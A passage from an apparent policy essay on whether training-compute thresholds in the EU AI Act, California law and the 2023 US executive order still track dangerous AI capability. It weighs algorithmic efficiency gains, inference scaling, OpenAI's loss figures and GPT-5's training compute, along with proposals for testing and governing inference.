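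Transformer considers serious cheating very unlikely because a company would have to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and also lie to the government about it, with a good chance of getting caught. This argument is persuasive about hiding an entire training run, but less so about favourable accounting. A developer near the threshold might choose distillation over further training, or publish its artificial text, without breaking any rule.

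Heim and Koessler thought compute thresholds were hard to evade, since a developer that cuts compute without changing its method gets a weaker model. This argument is weaker if the developer can change its method. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites four techniques that Pistillo and Villalobos identified for reaching frontier capability below a threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model the developer has already trained, and using more compute when the model answers. The European rules count the compute used to produce reused parts, but not the compute used in answering.

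### Which errors a first filter can tolerate

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that developers release 1,000 general-purpose models in a year and ten of them are dangerous. A compute threshold picks out 30 models, including eight of the dangerous ones. If the government banned every model above the threshold, it would block 22 harmless ones. If it only required testing, and the tests worked, those 22 could be released after some expense and delay. Either way, the two dangerous models below the threshold would be released untested.

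Testing therefore corrects false alarms but not misses. A lower threshold would miss fewer dangerous models but require more tests. If it selected 200 models, including nine of the ten dangerous ones, regulators would need 170 extra tests to find one more. Transformer uses this kind of reasoning to argue that testing every model would ruin many start-ups and waste effort on thousands of harmless models. That is a fair reply to anyone who would abandon filters altogether, but it doesn't answer Hooker, whose index is also a filter and would select only a small share of models.

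False alarms still burden developers under the AI Act, because the duties apply while the Commission considers a developer's objection. The developer can support the objection with test results or forecasts, but not with safeguards it has added or planned. Even after accepting an objection, the Commission can reverse its decision if the facts change or the information proves misleading.

This procedure compares a model with other models, and the Commission expects the standard to change as capabilities and risks do. A model that was among the strongest in 2025 might not qualify two years later, even though it would be just as able to help someone write code to attack a computer network. The second stage could then exempt a model that the first stage had correctly flagged.

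Missing a dangerous model matters less if regulators already know about the danger. Transformer predicted that new dangers would appear first in the models trained with the most compute. If so, testing those models would warn regulators before smaller models gain the same abilities. The warning would help with preparing defences, but it wouldn't oblige the developers of smaller models to test them or protect them from theft. A miss is worse when a dangerous ability first appears in a model below the threshold, as it might with a biology tool or an unusually efficient training method, because regulators then get no warning.

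Governments can tolerate even fewer misses when they use thresholds to restrain AI rather than only to choose which models to test. *The Closing Window* (2026), a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, sets two conditions for training thresholds to work. Advanced models must need large clusters that someone monitors, and any model developers can train below the threshold must stay harmless. A first filter can still work despite some exceptions to the second condition if regulators have another way to cover those models. Transformer suggested covering models whose abilities are similar to those of models above the threshold, as some versions of SB 1047 did. The Commission can already designate a model below 10^25 FLOP, but it has to learn about the model first, and its developer has no duty to notify the Commission.

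## Algorithmic efficiency and the falling cost of a given capability

A fixed compute threshold works best if the training compute needed for a given capability stays about the same, but that amount has fallen quickly. Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a training method yields per unit of compute. It rises when researchers find better network designs, training procedures or training text. A method that reaches the same result with half the operations is twice as efficient.

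Effective compute combines this gain with the physical count:

effective compute = physical compute × efficiency gain since a base year

If methods have improved tenfold since 2023, a training run of 10^25 FLOP has an effective compute of 10^26 FLOP in 2023 terms. It should produce a model about as capable as one trained with ten times as many operations in 2023. Under the laws, only physical operations count, so the run is still measured as 10^25 FLOP.

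### Measuring algorithmic progress

The most direct way to measure efficiency is to repeat an old result with newer methods and count the operations. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown did this in 2020 for image recognition. They found that matching AlexNet, the 2012 contest winner, took 44 times less compute by 2019. This is harder to do for language models, because few later models both have a known compute total and perform about as well as an older one.

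Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used statistics instead. They began with a scaling law that predicts a model's loss, L, from its number of parameters, N, and of training tokens, D:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β

A, B, α and β are constants that researchers fit to data. Ho and colleagues let each parameter and each token count for more as the years pass, so that a model from 2020 behaves like a somewhat larger one from 2019. They fitted the yearly gains to the losses of 231 models from 2012 to 2023, measured on Wikipedia articles and on the Penn Treebank, an older collection of text. Since training compute is about 6ND, the gains for parameters and tokens together give the gain in effective compute. If effective compute doubles in eight months without any extra operations, the compute needed for a fixed loss halves in the same time.

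Their central estimate was a halving every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. That interval means methods became between 1.8 and 6.3 times as efficient each year. The ten statistical models that fitted best gave a similar median of 7.8 months, but a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months.

The range is wide partly because researchers adopted better methods and bigger budgets at the same time, so their effects are hard to separate. Ho and colleagues also couldn't tell whether developers had found better text or learned to use text better. This matters little for a threshold, since either change lowers the compute a developer needs. More importantly, they studied only pre-training and left out gains from fine-tuning or from prompting a model to reason step by step.

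Ho and colleagues' estimate, extended over 2014 to 2023, implies that methods became about 22,000 times as efficient. They advised caution about that number because they never observed a gain of that size directly and some innovations may help only large models. Physical compute grew about a millionfold over the same years. They attributed 60 to 95 per cent of the improvement in performance to larger models and datasets, and the rest to algorithms. Their study therefore supports the premise that more compute makes models more capable, but it undermines the idea that reaching a given capability takes a fixed number of operations.

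### Do small developers gain as much?

If better methods mostly help the largest training runs, a fixed threshold is safer than the 22,000-fold figure suggests, because developers below it gain less. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this by training small models with and without the main innovations of the period. Most single changes, such as a different optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters), saved less than half the compute. Together, the changes they tested made small-scale training 7.9 times as efficient. This was less than the 21.7 times expected from multiplying the separate gains, so the improvements partly overlapped.

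Gundlach and colleagues then compared the transformer with the LSTM, an earlier type of language network, at several sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with compute, from 7.9-fold at a modest level of performance to 29-fold at a better one. They extrapolated the trend to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical amount of training compute for notable models in 2023, and got 352-fold. Dividing compute better between model size and data added a factor of 3.7, and all other changes added about 2.6. Together these give a 3,360-fold gain from 2012 to 2023. The transformer and the better division of compute, whose benefits both depend on scale, account for 88 per cent of it on a logarithmic scale. For a training run of only 10^16 FLOP, the gain might be 20-fold.

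A 3,360-fold gain over eleven years is about 2.1-fold a year, which means the compute needed for a given capability halved about every eleven months. This is slower than the eight-month halving time that Ho and colleagues estimated, but within their interval. The estimate rests on a long extrapolation, since the largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, about a six-thousandth of GPT-3's. It is also sensitive to how quickly LSTMs improve with scale. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a total gain of 6,930-fold from the same research, about twice as large.

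Gundlach and colleagues also point out that the measured rate of progress depends on the starting point, which affects any forecast from these numbers. In their example, a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models gains 63 per cent a year in efficiency when measured against LSTMs, but has a constant twofold advantage when measured against ordinary transformers. A legislator who set a threshold in 2023 needs to know how much methods have improved since then. Leading developers already had the transformer and divided compute well by 2023. They can't make those two gains again, so the historical rate could overstate later progress.

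Later work suggests that other gains have continued, especially from data. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models on different combinations of public training recipes and public datasets, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. At 10^19 FLOP, a millionth of the European threshold, newer datasets made training 12 times as efficient and newer recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, training became 44 times as efficient in six years, which means the compute needed for a given result halved about every thirteen months. Small developers can get all of these gains because the recipes and datasets are public. The scores came from ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice, so the result is weak evidence about dangerous capabilities. But it fills a gap in the work of Gundlach and colleagues, who ran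 no experiments on data.

It is still unclear whether recent methods favour large training runs. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* tests whether models' gain from extra compute changed after 2023. The estimated gain was higher in every later period, as one would expect if new methods worked best at scale, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

For a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, the relevant efficiency gains are those available just below it, which may be larger than those in a small experiment. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example in which mixture-of-experts designs improve efficiency by a factor of only 1.1 at 10^20 FLOP but 4 at 10^25. A developer below the threshold can still be a large company, so scale-dependence protects the threshold far more against university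 laboratories than against a firm that can train with 5 × 10^24 FLOP.

The tendency of algorithmic progress to favor large training runs might weaken if governments limited compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that researchers may have developed methods suited to large runs because their budgets kept growing. Under a long-term limit on compute, they might work on getting more from small runs. A strict cap could therefore encourage progress that makes the cap less effective. Current thresholds don't cap training, so their effect should be weaker, though they do give developers some reason to stay below them.

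### OpenAI's loss figures

In November 2026 OpenAI published pre-training losses for its own models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), and these seem to show much faster progress. The paper also proposes using this measure for shared safety standards. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is as unsure, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

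In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the pretraining losses of 13 models since GPT-3.5 for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. All the models were tested on the same held-out sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

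A falling loss alone doesn't show that methods became more efficient, because a developer can also lower it by using more compute. Under the scaling law of Kaplan and colleagues, in which loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, a fall from 0.91 to 0.76 takes about 37 times the effective compute. That figure is only a rough illustration, because they fitted the exponent to ordinary text rather than code. OpenAI could have used 37 times as many operations with the same methods, the same number with methods 37 times as efficient, or some mixture. More operations would put the model further above the legal thresholds, while better methods would let a similar model fall below them.

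In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) offers an ordinary explanation that fits the timing of the break. gw argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once, with plenty of unused compute available. OpenAI's Greg Brockman had described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming together. If gw is right, the steep slope reflects OpenAI catching up, and extending it into 2027 would be a mistake. gw doesn't claim to have proved this, but treats it as the default explanation unless someone offers a better one.

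The measurement may also be at fault. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into tokens, which would affect the comparison between older and newer models. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the shape of the curve was an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admitted having little held-out data. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, METR found no similar break in two broad indexes of capability.

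Loss also doesn't measure improvements made after pre-training. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the models improved greatly. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) compares GPT-4o with o3, a model that reasons before it answers. Their pre-training losses were about the same, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a capability scale and o3 scored 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) makes the same point, though it also includes a falling loss curve for Anthropic's models. An estimate of efficiency based only on pre-training loss would have shown little progress in years when developers learned to get much more from similar base models.

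### What 10^26 FLOP in 2023 would be in 2026

President Biden's order set its threshold of 10^26 FLOP in October 2023. If the compute needed for a fixed capability halves every T months, then after t months a capability that once took C₀ operations takes

C = C₀ × 2^(−t/T)

If the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, it falls by a factor of 27 over the 38 months from October 2023 to December 2026. A capability that took 10^26 FLOP when Biden signed the order would then take about 4 × 10^24. If the compute needed halves every year, the factor is 9, and the same capability would take about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

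| Assumed rate | FLOP needed in December 2026 | Share of the 10^26 line | Share of the 10^25 line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving every 14.3 months (slow end for Ho and colleagues) | 1.6 × 10^25 | 16% | 160% |
| Halving every 12 months | 1.1 × 10^25 | 11% | 110% |
| 2.1-fold a year (Gundlach and colleagues) | 9.5 × 10^24 | 10% | 95% |
| Halving every 8 months | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4% | 37% |
| Halving every 4.5 months (fast end for Ho and colleagues) | 2.9 × 10^23 | 0.3% | 3% |

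At every rate in the table, a developer could use far less than 10^26 FLOP to match the capability that the American threshold originally marked. If the compute required halves every eight months, it would have fallen below the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP in January 2026. If it halves every year, it would do so around the end of February 2027.

If the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, a model trained in December 2026 with 10^26 FLOP, the American threshold, has the same effective compute as one trained with 2.7 × 10^27 FLOP in October 2023. A model that meets this fixed legal threshold is therefore much stronger than one that would have met it in 2023.

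GPT-4 was the main reference for Europe's threshold. If training GPT-4 took 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and the compute needed to match its performance has halved every eight months since its release in March 2023, then matching it would take about 4 × 10^23 FLOP in December 2026, slightly more than OpenAI used to train GPT-3.

Other recent estimates range from similar to much faster. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 study for an improvement of roughly two- to sixfold a year, which matches the interval of Ho and colleagues. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites a 2025 estimate of about sixfold for modern models, and estimates that effective compute grows about tenfold a year when cheaper hardware and rising investment are included. Reviews often repeat the same few studies, so these figures are not independent evidence of a fast rate.

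*The Closing Window* cites estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves between threefold and sixtyfold a year. The sixtyfold rate can't have held since October 2023, because 2 × 10^20 FLOP would now achieve what took 10^26 FLOP then, and a single H100 could train such a model in about a week. Very high rates may describe a particular capability over a short time, but they make poor long-range forecasts.

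The eight-month figure also calls for caution because it is based on how well models published by 2023 predict text. Given the slower rates reported by Gundlach and colleagues and by Patel and Han, a yearly halving of the compute needed for a given capability is a reasonable, cautious assumption for pre-training. Reinforcement learning adds gains that neither group measured. The evidence is good enough to reject a stable relationship between training operations and capability, but not to choose a precise rate at which a law should lower its compute threshold.

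### The access effect and the performance effect

Better methods also help the companies with the most compute. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) therefore argue in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that overseeing large developers remains useful as efficiency improves. They describe an access effect, in which a given level of performance costs less over time, so more people can reach it. They also describe a performance effect, in which a given budget buys better performance over time, so the developer with the biggest budget can build something new.

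Their model works in dollars. An investment i buys a compute budget b, which depends on hardware prices, and the budget gives a performance p, which depends on algorithms:

b = f_h(i) and p = f_a(b)

Both functions improve over time, which shifts the whole curve of performance against investment. The access effect is the fall in the investment needed to reach a given performance, and the performance effect is the rise in the performance that a given investment achieves.

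A legal threshold of 10^25 FLOP covers more developers as chips get cheaper, because more of them can afford that much compute. But it may stop covering developers who use better algorithms to reach the same capability with fewer operations. Pilz and colleagues report that training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. They also report that GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and that two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price.

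Suppose that a new capability would take 8 × 10^26 FLOP with today's methods and that the need halves every eight months. One developer can spend 2 × 10^26 FLOP on a training run, and another can spend 6.25 × 10^24. The large developer gets the capability after two halvings, or 16 months. The small one has to wait for seven halvings, or 56 months. For the 40 months in between, only a model above both legal lines has the capability. In general, the delay is

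delay = T × log₂(large budget / small budget)

If the cost halves every year, the delay in this example is five years. It is longer if the large developer keeps increasing its budget or keeps its best methods secret, and Pilz and colleagues consider both realistic. Methods that work better at larger scale would also lengthen the delay, because the small developer would gain less from them.

Other changes shorten the delay. A large developer can publish its model's parameters, which gives the capability to everyone at once. A small developer can distil a stronger model instead of waiting for better methods, and DeepSeek's low-cost models suggest that a developer with less compute can follow closely behind the leaders. The lead also shrinks when there is little left to improve. Pilz and colleagues give the example of programs that read handwritten digits. These have been over 99 per cent accurate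 since the early 2000s, so extra compute no longer gives a useful advantage.

### New capabilities and fixed dangers

Because of the performance effect, a compute threshold is still useful if the main danger lies in capabilities that no earlier model had. Nobody knows in advance what the strongest new model will be able to do, and that model will probably come from a developer with a very large budget. A threshold that covers such developers will trigger tests where surprises are most likely, even if it is set far from any level of compute at which danger has been measured. The falling cost of older capabilities matters little in this case, because regulators have already seen them and can judge whether they are dangerous.

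On this view, a regulator should even raise the threshold as training runs grow, so that it still picks out the leading models. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that Erben and colleagues recommended raising the European threshold to 10^26 FLOP and reviewing it regularly.

The performance effect doesn't help if the danger begins at a fixed level of capability. A model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen is no less dangerous because a stronger model exists elsewhere. If the first such model takes 10^26 FLOP to train, testing it gives a warning. Three years later, many developers may be able to build an equivalent with a tenth or less of the compute, and a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would place no duties on them. The regulator should therefore lower the threshold by a factor of ten every 27 to 40 months, based on the two rates in the worked example.

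California's law defines catastrophic risk by fixed amounts of harm, and the help needed to cause that harm doesn't increase as the best models improve. Yet the models that meet the law's compute threshold are increasingly capable.

Lowering the threshold to 4 × 10^24 FLOP would cover efficient models that match the frontier of 2023, but also much weaker models trained less efficiently, because training compute doesn't measure the quality of the methods used. *The Closing Window* describes a limit to repeated reductions, since governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible if one consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model. Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who wrote the paper, would therefore also restrict some research on algorithms if governments decided to halt dangerous development. He acknowledges that such restrictions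 would be hard to enforce and to verify between countries.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that the AI Act has no formula for adjusting its threshold automatically. Such a formula would be hard to write because real trends support both raising the threshold and lowering it. A single threshold can serve both purposes only if it stays low enough to catch models with a fixed level of dangerous capability, which means testing a growing number of ordinary models.

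Pilz and colleagues accept that dangerous capabilities spread, and say that overseeing large developers addresses the most severe risks "at least for a time". They want governments to use that time to prepare. For example, a company with the first model that can find serious software flaws could help fix them before weaker models can exploit them. This works where defenders can act on the warning. They note that in biotechnology, attackers may keep a large advantage even when defenders have better models, so a government would need to limit the spread of a dangerous capability before developers below the threshold can reproduce it.

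## Compute used while a model is answering

Better algorithms reduce the compute a developer needs for training. A trained model can also become more capable by using more compute on each problem, which researchers call inference scaling. Inference scaling weakens the fourth premise of the argument for compute thresholds, that most of what a model can do comes from the compute used to train it.

### How extra compute improves an answer

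A language model performs roughly the same number of operations for every token it writes, so a model that answers immediately uses little compute, however hard the question is. With a chain of thought, the model writes out intermediate steps and builds on them before it answers. A chain of 10,000 tokens takes about a thousand times as much compute as an answer of ten tokens.

Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, call this sequential scaling. In parallel scaling, the model makes many separate attempts at the same problem. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

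1 − (1 − p)^k

If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds 2 per cent of the time has an 87 per cent chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. Real gains are usually smaller because a model tends to repeat its mistakes. Someone also has to find the successful attempt. A computer can run a program or check a formal proof, but many questions have no such test. For those, developers can choose the most common answer, which fails if most of the answers share the same error, or use a second model to score them.

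Agents, models that work through many steps using software tools, can combine the two methods. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave a model with 27 billion parameters a budget of 100 agents on tasks such as writing formal proofs and exploiting software flaws. Ten teams of ten beat 100 independent agents on 10 of 12 tasks, and beat a single team of 100 on all four tasks where both were tested. Collaboration raised the average quality of an attempt, and using several teams gave more chances of an unusually good result. At equal dollar cost, the small model's teams beat a frontier model on half the tasks. However, a program could score every attempt in these tasks, which is the most favourable case for parallel scaling. A model of that size would need about 62 trillion training tokens to reach the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP,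 four times as many as Meta used for Llama 3.

Game-playing programs depended on inference compute long before language models did. Ord (2025) gives the example of AlphaGo Zero in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*. Without looking ahead, its trained network had an Elo rating of 3,055, about the level of a human professional. When the network guided a search through possible moves, its rating rose to 5,185, far above any human's.

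### OpenAI's o1

Early language models gained little from thinking for longer. One mistake in a long chain of reasoning can spoil everything after it, so more steps meant more chances to go wrong. Reinforcement learning changed this by rewarding chains that ended in a correct answer. OpenAI reported that its o1 model learned to notice and correct its mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones and try another approach when the first failed. A longer chain then gave the model more chances to fix errors.

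OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) shows the model's accuracy rising smoothly with both the compute used for reinforcement learning and the time it spent thinking. On the AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American secondary-school students, o1 solved 74 per cent of problems with one answer each, 83 per cent by voting among 64 answers, and 93 per cent when a scoring model ranked 1,000 answers. For GPT-4o, an earlier model without this training, voting among 64 answers raised the score only from 9 to 13 per cent.

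A version of o1 trained further on programming scored 213 points in an international contest that allowed 50 submissions per problem. The same model scored 362, above the gold-medal threshold, when the limit was raised to 10,000 submissions per problem and nothing else changed.

Within weeks, Dean Ball wrote in Hyperdimensional that SB 1047, the California bill Newsom vetoed that month, would probably not have covered o1-preview and o1-mini, the first two versions OpenAI released. The bill's supporters had meant it to cover the next generation of frontier models.

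### What more inference compute achieved in 2025 and 2026

Some of the most direct evidence comes from *More compute, more capability*, a study by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. Researchers ran the same models with different token limits. Raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software engineering tasks by about 25 per cent. Raising it to 5 million improved performance on maths and academic questions by about 22 per cent. In AISI's own cybersecurity tests, models solved about 8 per cent of the tasks only when they had between 10 and 50 million tokens.

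Newer models gained more from the extra tokens. AISI defines a model's time horizon as how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes 80 per cent of the time. For the strongest models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the horizon on cybersecurity tasks from about 2 hours to 14. In AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 attacked simulated networks. Using 100 million tokens instead of 10 million improved results by up to 59 per cent, with no sign of a plateau, and required no special skill from the person running the model.

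Some of this improvement may come from letting a model finish long tasks that it was already able to do. The forum post *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that people also spend more on longer tasks, roughly in proportion to their length. AISI found a similar pattern in models, where agents used thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute and millions on one that takes an hour. Either way, a safety test that stops too early will underestimate what the model can do.

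Extra compute doesn't help on every task. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, every model stopped improving within its usual token limit. AISI concludes that gains are largest where an agent can check its own work, as in coding, mathematics and hacking. This supports regulators' concern about cyberattacks, but the size of the effect on biological weapons is much less certain, since an agent can't check a laboratory procedure by running code.

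Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, compared public test results to see how much training compute can be replaced by inference. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens to score 70 per cent, while models trained with ten times as much compute needed 111,300. Ruiloba Portilla reports a gap of 1.4 orders of magnitude, a factor of 25, although these two token counts differ by a factor of 14. The gap in compute is probably smaller than the gap in tokens, because a smaller model uses less compute to produce each token.

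Models with more training compute scored higher at every token budget, and scores eventually levelled off in every period studied. In one comparison of two models released together, the larger gained five times as much from each extra token on a hard scientific coding test, while the smaller gained more on an easier test. Ruiloba Portilla concludes that thresholds are still useful. However, the analysis covers only single attempts, leaving out repeated sampling, which produced some of o1's largest gains. It also relies on outside estimates of training compute for most closed models.

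### A million hard questions

Consider a model with 10^11 active parameters that took 10^25 FLOP to train. It uses about 2 × 10^11 FLOP for each token it writes. Suppose it makes 1,000 attempts at each question and writes 100,000 tokens per attempt:

- one attempt takes 2 × 10^16 FLOP
- one question takes 2 × 10^19 FLOP
- a million questions take 2 × 10^25 FLOP

Answering the million questions takes twice as much compute as training the model, and no legal threshold includes any of it. The true total would be higher, because the attention mechanism uses more compute as the text gets longer. A standard design of this size, with 80 layers of width 10,000, would need about 40 per cent more compute over a chain of 100,000 tokens, according to the formula that Ellis-Mohr and colleagues use.

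Adding this compute to the legal total wouldn't identify the dangerous uses. A chatbot built on the same model could write a billion answers of 1,000 tokens a day and reach 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days without working on a hard problem. Someone who wants to break into a particular network may need the model to answer only one hard question, which takes 1/500,000 of the model's training compute.

### Ord's case against thresholds, and the replies

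Toby Ord made the best-known argument that inference scaling undermines thresholds in February 2025. As a rule of thumb, he treats a tenfold increase in inference compute as worth 0.7 of a tenfold increase in pre-training compute. Written as a formula, this is

equivalent training compute = actual training compute × (increase in inference compute)^0.7

A model trained with 10^24 FLOP that uses 10,000 times its normal inference compute would then perform like one trained with 6 × 10^26 FLOP, which Ord rounds to 10^27. Its training compute is a tenth of the European threshold, but it would perform like a model well above the American threshold. A user who needs this performance for only a few important tasks could pay for a very large increase in inference compute.

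Ord acknowledged that many methods stop working long before a 10,000-fold increase. He cited OpenAI's o3, which had used 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, as evidence that the limit was rising. These are different models, so the comparison doesn't show that one model keeps improving over that whole range. AISI's results show continued gains over a tenfold or twentyfold range, mostly in cybersecurity.

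Ruiloba Portilla and Ord disagree about how far inference compute can substitute for training compute, but their estimates of the amount needed are similar. Replacing a tenfold increase in training compute takes 27 times as much inference compute by Ord's rule and 25 times as much by Ruiloba Portilla's estimate. An increase of that size is realistic, so a model trained with slightly over 10^24 FLOP could plausibly match an ordinary model at the European threshold on tasks that suit long reasoning. There is much weaker evidence that extra inference compute could make a 10^24 FLOP model match one trained with 10^27.

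Heim and Koessler published their defence of thresholds as a first filter before o1 appeared, and it applies only partly to this problem. Extra inference compute also helps models above the threshold, so the strongest systems should still be among them. Ord moved closer to this position during 2025. In his February abstract, he warned that rapid inference scaling would "derail" governance through thresholds. In the revised version for GovAI in October, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord (2025) wrote that inference scaling complicates thresholds but that governments need not abandon them, partly because the most capable models will probably still use a lot of training compute.

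The reply works for finding the strongest model, but not for finding every model that can do a given dangerous task. Goemans, Altman and colleagues, researchers at Google DeepMind and GovAI, make this point in the position paper *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (2026). They accept that a weak base model limits what extra inference can achieve. But as widely available models improve, more people can reach a dangerous level of capability by adding inference compute, even if the leading developers stay ahead. They cite a model with 4 billion parameters that matched OpenAI's larger o3-mini by repeatedly combining its own answers.

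Compute used in answering can also feed back into training. A developer can let a model reason at length, keep its best answers and train a new model to produce them more directly. AlphaGo Zero improved by repeating this cycle many times. Ord notes that this compute counts towards the European total, but the duties begin only when the developer puts the model on the EU market. He also saw the lack of a public success with language models as a reason for doubt. Ruiloba Portilla finds that the necessary conditions are in place, since the cost of running one set of tests at a given level of performance has been falling about 73-fold a year. However, Ruiloba Portilla can't tell from public data whether developers are using the method.

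### Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, was better than GPT-4.5 at many useful tasks but probably took less compute to train. Each earlier generation of GPT had used about 100 times as much training compute as the one before. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, continuing that trend would have required 10^27 FLOP for pre-training.

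Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the drop to post-training. Developers had usually spent about 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. Epoch AI estimates that new reasoning methods gave the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training compute. In its example, a developer that would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could cut pre-training to $20 million and leave post-training unchanged. OpenAI could have applied the methods to a larger model, but that would have taken more experiments, data and time, and it faced competitive pressure to release a model.

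The comparison relies on outside estimates and covers only the final training run. OpenAI's projected spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 may have cost more to develop overall. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments. The compute totals used in law exclude failed experiments, so they omit much of the compute a developer uses to find a better method.

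Epoch AI expected the drop to be temporary. Post-training compute had been growing so fast that it would soon make up a large share of the total, and further growth would then need bigger training budgets. Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI's pre-training loss has fallen faster since February 2026, which is consistent with a return to larger training runs, but better methods could also have caused this.

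GPT-5 matters for thresholds because it shows that a developer's best model is not always the one it trained with the most compute. Epoch AI found that most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. If GPT-4 used 2 × 10^25 FLOP, those models used less than 6 × 10^25, above the European threshold but below the American one.

### Why chips may matter more

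Inference scaling makes training compute a worse guide to what a model can do, but it can make control of chips more valuable. After training a model, a developer can use the same chips to run many copies of it at once. Ord calculates that if each copy needs 100 times as much compute, the developer can run only a hundredth as many. A country that steals a model's parameters still needs chips to use them widely. The forum post *Scaling inference* argues that the country with the most chips and electricity could outcompete the country that stole the model.

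In the worked example, making 1,000 attempts at one question takes about 14 hours on a single H100 running at the useful speed Meta got in training. Inference often runs less efficiently, so it could take longer. A company that wanted to answer a million such questions every day would need about 580,000 H100s, seven times the capacity of Huawei's Horinger site. Chip controls can therefore limit a country that wants to use AI throughout its economy or armed forces, but they can do little to stop a small group from using AI to answer one hard question.

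Ord also warns in his October version that someone who steals a model to get help with a chemical or biological weapon needs good answers to only a few questions, and inference scaling increases the number of models that can give them. Inference is also easier than training to spread across many sites and owners, so he expects export controls, customer checks and monitoring of data centres to become less effective at limiting who can use AI. American export controls have already faced part of this problem with Nvidia's H20, a chip weak enough to sell to China legally but good at inference. Controls written to limit training therefore need different technical limits to restrict inference as well.

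### Proposals to govern inference

Ord considered adding inference compute to the legal thresholds but saw that a model's classification would then depend on how each person used it, whereas a training threshold classifies a model once. He also suggested a lower threshold, such as 10^24 FLOP, for models whose post-training lets them benefit from long reasoning. That would be easier to apply, but as reasoning becomes standard it would cover most models above 10^24 FLOP, including many harmless ones.

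Testing models with several amounts of inference compute is more practical. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends reporting capability as a curve over inference compute instead of a single score. The EU's code of practice already requires developers of the most advanced models to take inference compute into account. A large developer could manage the compute needed for these tests. If the model in the worked example attempted 100 tasks ten times each, with 100 million tokens per attempt, the tests would take 2 × 10^22 FLOP, or 0.2 per cent of its training compute. Many outside testers would still struggle to afford this, as it amounts to about 14,000 hours of H100 time. The bigger limitation is that the duty to test applies only to models the law already covers.

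In *The Inference Gap*, Caparelli Piochi also proposes that developers declare the largest reasoning budget a user can set for one call to a model, and keep records of the model's reasoning in high-risk uses. A limit on each call is easy to get around, since a user can make a thousand calls and combine the results. Records would help investigators, but the written reasoning doesn't always reflect how the model reached its answer. Caparelli Piochi notes that providers can't enforce a declared budget on models that people download.

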